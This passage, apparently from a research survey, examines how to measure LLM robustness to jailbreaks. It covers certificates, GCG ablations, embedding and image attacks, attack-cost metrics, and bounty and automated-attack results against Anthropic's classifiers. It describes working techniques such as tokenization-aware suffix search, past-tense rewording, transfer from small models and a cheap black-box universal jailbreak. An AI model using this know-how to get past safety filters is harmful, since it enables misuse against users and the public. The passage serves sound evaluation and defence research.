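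The choice of attacker also mattered. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them did alone. Overall success rates were similar against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

### What could replace a reference attack

Researchers disagree about how to test defenses when they have no attack as trustworthy as PGD. All the proposed methods are useful for breaking defenses, but they differ in how much can be learned from a failed attempt.

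Nasr and colleagues want evaluation to resemble computer security, where people gain confidence in a system when skilled attackers who know how it works and have good tools repeatedly fail to break it. They argue that image classifiers were the exception, because simple algorithms attacked them better than any person could. They advise developers to try to break their own defenses by hand and to release them in a form that outsiders can easily attack. Companies that hire testers should give them full details of the defense.

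A failed attack by human testers is stronger evidence of robustness if those testers have rarely missed a breakable system. The competitors together missed none of 29 breakable scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, we could be 95% confident that such a group misses fewer than about 10% of similar ones. With a miss rate that low, the group's failure to break a model would raise a 50% chance that the model is robust to at least 91%. But the scenarios shared tasks, models and participants, so the true miss rate could be higher. A single expert's failure would be much weaker evidence, since even the best individual missed a quarter of the scenarios.

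Too few outsiders may also be willing to test defenses. Schwinn and colleagues predict that third parties will break fewer language model defenses than image defenses, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks take a lot of effort. A published defense might then stay unbroken for years only because nobody had seriously attacked it.

Schwinn and colleagues instead suggest making the problem simpler and easier to measure. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then see whether an attack can get the key. As in other known-answer tests, a failure shows that the attack is weak but provides no evidence about whether an ordinary model is robust. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest narrow goals, such as making a model use slurs. A simple program can detect slurs, which removes most judging errors, but a successful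 prompt could still exist even if the search fails to find one.

The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that simplified problems may leave out what matters in practice. People discovered that rewording a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models of the time, which automated attacks had not revealed. A search that reliably found hidden triggers could still have missed this, so its success with triggers wouldn't show that it can find ordinary jailbreaks.

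*Claudini* proposes having AI agents write new attacks for each defense, and argues that nobody should believe a robustness claim unless the defense has survived those attacks. This would address the shortage of outside testers, since agents can adapt an attack without waiting for a person to take an interest. The proposal is sound as a minimum requirement, because any defense that agents break is not robust.

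If a defense survives the agents' attacks, that is weaker evidence of robustness. The paper treats its results as only a lower limit on what research agents can do. Its two best agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea, so if both failed, that would be weaker evidence than two unrelated failures. The algorithms also searched only for short strings of tokens that force a chosen output, so even if they failed, a handwritten template might still work.

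*Claudini* cites an earlier test in which the best agents broke 75% of image defenses written as puzzles but only 21% of those from real research. If all of the real defenses were breakable, the agents' power was 0.21, and their failure would raise a 50% chance of robustness to just 56%. The test dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so their power is probably higher now. The gap between the two figures is also a reason for caution about the approach that Schwinn and colleagues favor, because an attacker's record on simplified problems can greatly overstate its power on real ones.

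Rando and colleagues doubt that the field can currently measure its progress. Researchers don't agree on what counts as harm, attackers can type anything, and companies change their models without notice, which makes many tests impossible to repeat. Even a perfect search could give the wrong answer if the judge is poor at recognizing harmful outputs. In one of their examples, a defense blocks any output that a filter similar to the judge classifies as harmful. The judge then finds almost no harmful answers, because those that get past the filter are the ones the judge also misses.

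On this view, a failed attack on a commercial chatbot is very weak evidence about the worst case. Successful attacks are much less open to doubt because others can check them by reading the output. There is also less doubt when the problem has precise rules. Rando and colleagues recommend such problems for scientific work, though they accept that demonstrations on real products are valuable when the harm is clear. For example, a researcher could ask whether any 20-token suffix makes a fixed open model print an exact phrase. A failed search would still not settle the question, but everyone would agree on what it had failed to find, and others could run a stronger search on the same model.

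## Formal guarantees, continuous inputs and claims limited by cost

A certificate could prove that no 20-token suffix makes a fixed model print an exact phrase. The certificates in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cover much smaller sets of changes to the prompt, and they apply to a filter that screens prompts rather than to the chatbot behind it.

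### Guarantees from erasing and masking tokens

The simplest certificates come from checking every case. Suppose a filter recognizes a harmful request when the request appears alone, and an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end. The defender runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the filter catches it whatever the suffix was.

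The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 40-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, the defender has to check 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 versions. Each check could also block a harmless message by mistake.

Randomized smoothing checks a random sample of altered prompts instead. A detector gives each prompt a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). The defender makes many copies of the prompt x, masks each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores for the copies to get g(x). The filter blocks the prompt if g(x) reaches a threshold τ.

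Now suppose that an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the masks cover all d of them, and the masked copy looks just like a masked copy of the original prompt. The other copies show at least one replaced token. Their counterparts contributed at most 1 − βᵈ to the original prompt's score, so even if the attacker brings all their scores down to 0,

g(attacked prompt) ≥ g(original prompt) − (1 − βᵈ).

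This holds for every choice of replacement tokens, including those that no search would try. If β is 0.25 and the original prompt scores 1, its score after seven replacements is at least 0.25⁷, or about 0.000061. After eight, the lower bound is about 0.000015. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the filter will catch this prompt after any seven replacements, but might miss it after eight.

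With such a low threshold, the filter blocks a message if the detector flags about one in 22,000 of its masked copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they have no independent estimate of how often it would block other harmless messages. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six test setups, the average number of replacements they could certify fell to zero. The filter would also require a lot of computation. If the detector outputs only yes or no, a prompt right at the threshold needs about 65,000 masked copies for a 95% chance that the detector flags at least one.

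On 50 harmful requests, a GPT-4o filter that replaces tokens at random instead of masking them withstood an average of 2.02 replacements anywhere in the prompt. In a second setting, Chen and colleagues added padding after each request to stand in for a suffix and altered everything except the first ten tokens. A Llama-3-8B filter then withstood an average of 6.57 replacements with masking and 6.41 with random replacement.

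Even these small numbers cover far more prompts than a search could try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³¹ ways to replace six tokens of a 20-token suffix, while a standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates. But those 4 × 10³¹ variants are still a tiny part of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

The figure of 2.02 partly reflects how short the requests are. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that changing about three well-chosen tokens removes, on average, a request's harmful meaning. An accurate filter should let the harmless version through, so it can't withstand many more replacements than that.

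A very large guarantee can also be worthless. If β is 1 in the padded setting, the masks cover everything after the first ten tokens, so changes there can't affect the score. The certified number of replacements is then infinite, but only because most of the message is hidden from the filter.

### Between the attack and the certificate

Chen and colleagues also attacked several defenses on three open models, using a modified GCG with 20-token suffixes. Under attack, the models refused only 0% to 2% of requests with the four defenses that involved no randomness, but 62% to 88% with defenses that randomly alter the prompt.

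The attack was this strong only because it avoided several common flaws. The table shows its average success rate, at 100 steps per request, against Llama-3-8B with a filter that blocks unnatural text.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0% |
| Uses gradients to choose swaps | 42.7% |
| Starts from the same suffix for every request | 36.0% |
| Ignores changes in how text splits into tokens | 9.3% |
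| Optimizes against the model without the filter | 8.0% |

The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make. A search works on tokens, but the finished prompt is sent as text, which the model's software may split into different tokens. Even an extra space can change the split, so a suffix that worked during the search can fail when someone types it. With 500 steps, the full method found a working suffix for 99.3% of requests, but a tester who made either of the last two mistakes would have reported a success rate below 10%.

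The attacker's knowledge mattered just as much. One defense adds a reminder to behave responsibly. On Llama-2-7B, it stopped every suffix that the researchers had optimized against the undefended model, but none that they had optimized against the defended one.

For the randomized defenses, the attack and the certificate give widely separated bounds on robustness. On Llama-3-8B with random masking, the attack failed on 80% of requests, but the certificate can't cover more than seven replacements at that masking rate. The share of requests that would withstand every 20-token suffix could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%. This comparison is rough, because the attack result includes refusals by the whole system, while the certificate covers only the filter. Chen and colleagues expect the true share to be quite low. They think the randomness obscures which changes help, so the search misses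 many suffixes that work.

The guarantee leaves out most of what real attackers do. It covers only replaced tokens, but a user can also insert or delete tokens, or reword the whole request as a role-play. It applies to one request at a time, and only if the detector classified that request as harmful. Each certificate is based on random samples, so it has up to a 1% chance of being wrong.

### Images and embeddings

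Gradient attacks work well again when a model accepts images. The model turns each image into a series of vectors, usually in the same format as token embeddings, and processes them with the text. An attacker with white-box access can therefore compute a gradient from the answer back to the pixels.

The image attack by Carlini and colleagues that succeeded every time targeted four open models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. It started from random pixels and ran PGD for up to 500 steps to try to make the model begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. The pixel changes it needed were small, with an average size (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others.

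This proves that these four models are not robust if the threat model includes images, since any user who can upload a picture can use the attack. It is weaker evidence about text. Carlini and colleagues based their conjecture about better text attacks partly on these images, which had shown that some embeddings lead to harmful output, but text might be unable to produce those embeddings.

Take a prompt of 20 embeddings for Llama-2-7B, each of which is a list of 4,096 numbers. An attacker who can set them directly has 81,920 numbers to adjust. Text can reach only 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ separate points in this continuous space, one for each sequence of 20 tokens. Let Lₑ be the lowest loss that any embeddings can give and Lₜ the lowest loss that any tokens can give. Every token sequence is also a sequence of embeddings, so

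Lₑ ≤ Lₜ.

A successful embedding attack shows that Lₑ is low, but Lₜ could still be high. Similarly, a mixture of tokens can lose its effect when an attack rounds it to real tokens.

A failed embedding attack can be more informative. If Lₑ is high, Lₜ must be high too, so a proof that no embeddings reach a low loss would also cover every text of that length. The attack searches a larger space than GCG does and can take small steps through it. If it passed the checks that PGD passes on images, its failure would be much better evidence than a failed GCG run, though still not a proof. The test is very strict, because a model with no text jailbreak could still fail it. An image attack can't replace the embedding attack, since the embeddings that images produce need not include those of any text.

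Attacking embeddings directly requires running a copy of the model. As Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, someone with the weights could instead retrain the model to stop refusing. Embedding attacks are therefore more useful for testing a model than for misusing it.

### What an attack costs

A developer may not need to show that no jailbreak exists. The model may be safe enough in practice if nobody can find one with a reasonable amount of time or money. For example, a jailbreak that takes days to find may not be a serious risk if the developer would detect and stop the search sooner.

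Jain and colleagues made an early version of this argument. They proposed limiting how many times attackers can run the model, instead of how they can change the prompt. GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, so a defense that increased that computation further could be valuable. They gave their attackers 513,000 model runs, the same number as an earlier GCG attack on two models.

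Jain and colleagues' best evidence came from filters that block text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, and at most 1% of them passed. Jain and colleagues then added perplexity to GCG's loss, so the search had to find suffixes that worked and looked natural. As they gave perplexity more weight, the attack's success rate quickly fell below that of plain requests. The filters also blocked about one harmless prompt in ten, which made them too strict for ordinary use.

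Jain and colleagues warned that text searches might improve rapidly, and the searches did improve rapidly. Chen and colleagues' attack got past the filter in their table, also a perplexity filter, on 88% of requests. It used 100 steps of at most 512 candidates each, about a tenth of the 2023 budget. The models and filter settings differed, and the attack reduced its search effort by reusing suffixes from earlier requests. Still, anyone who had concluded from the 2023 result that such attacks were impractical would have been wrong.

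*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's cost in arithmetic operations. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. In this study, each GCG step tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which counts as three more runs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, that comes to

131 × 2 × 7,000,000,000 × 100 ≈ 180 trillion operations,

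plus the cost of generating and judging an answer. A template attack, which puts the request into ready-made wording, has only those last two costs. PAIR also has to run the model that rewrites the prompt.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested these three attacks on ten models, with up to ten steps per request. For each attack, they plotted the share of requests it broke against the average computation it used per request. For some of the models, the table shows how many trillion operations it took to break half of 200 harmful requests.

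| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

GCG cost 20 times as much on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, while templates cost less than three times as much. An attacker can choose the method with the lowest cost, so a tester who used only GCG would have overestimated the cost of breaking the larger model by a factor of about 17. Extra safety training on Qwen3 somewhat raised the cost of PAIR and templates but made GCG more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used natural-language attacks, which are unlike GCG's suffixes. Even on the safety-trained model, costs varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, and harassment cost far more to elicit than help with cybercrime.

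Reporting results this way is better than giving a single success rate, because it shows how much effort the attacker needed. But "not reached" in the table means only that GCG succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten steps. Ten steps test 1,280 candidates, 1/200 of the number in a standard run. The study also left out attacks adapted to a defense, which would probably have needed less effort to succeed.

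Its approach comes from computer security, where the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor. Cryptographers aim for an enormous work factor. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. A method a million times faster would still take 10 million years. The GCG runs in *Risk Under Pressure* took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Even a model that withstood a full day of such computation would have little margin, since a search ten times as efficient would need less than two and a half hours.

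A measured cost is also only an upper limit on the cost of breaking the model. An attack that succeeds for $1,000 shows that $1,000 is enough, but a better attack might cost $10. The search algorithms that AI agents wrote for *Claudini* succeeded on more requests than earlier algorithms did with the same computation per attack. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak below $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore depends on the techniques its testers used. To rule out cheaper attacks, a developer would need to prove a minimum cost, and Jain and colleagues left open whether that is possible.

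Attackers can also share the cost. If a search for a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use the result, that is $10 per person. They can also search on a cheaper model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on a model with half a billion parameters, and these suffixes worked on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters.

### Anthropic's classifiers under test

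Anthropic's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show what can happen after a long search fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check both the user's messages and the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks.

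Anthropic invited outside testers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No one got all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though some testers extracted part of the information. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

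If testers find universal jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate, then by the 3/n rule, finding none in 4,720 hours gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,600 hours. A rate just below that would still produce several universal jailbreaks in a year of work by a small team.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

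The public test was easier for participants in two ways. They could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week, though it could in normal use. The prototype had also been stricter, refusing too many harmless questions. But chance alone could explain the different results. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of testing would find none about 28% of the time.

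*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of filters of the earlier design found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Anthropic then built a system in which a filter that uses little compute passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate one. In about 569,000 queries, participants in its reward program found no jailbreak that got every question answered. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

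The newest system in the paper also checks the model's internal activity. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and they found serious weaknesses less often than in any earlier version. The lower rate is evidence of improvement, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence, because at the rate seen in the public test, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. Participants in the previous system's reward program had also found none.

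A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). Their automated search found a universal jailbreak for the filters that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. The search cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, and its only feedback was whether the system blocked each query. A similar search against the filter that screened messages to GPT-5 cost about $210. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had beaten its filters.

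The $330 excludes months of research, and the attack needed a simple jailbreak written by a person to get past the model's own refusals. Davies and colleagues also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The search set off the filters so often that an ordinary account would probably have been banned before the search finished. The researchers therefore recommend watching for suspicious patterns across many queries, as well as checking each conversation. With such monitoring, a company could reasonably claim that this search is hard to carry out unnoticed, even though the filters are vulnerable to it. That claim wouldn't cover anyone who obtained the finished jailbreak, because they wouldn't need to repeat the search.

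Anthropic strengthened its safeguards again in 2026, after a jailbreak of its newer models led the US government to impose export controls. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a new filter in Fable 5 blocks the technique used in that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would stop a new one.
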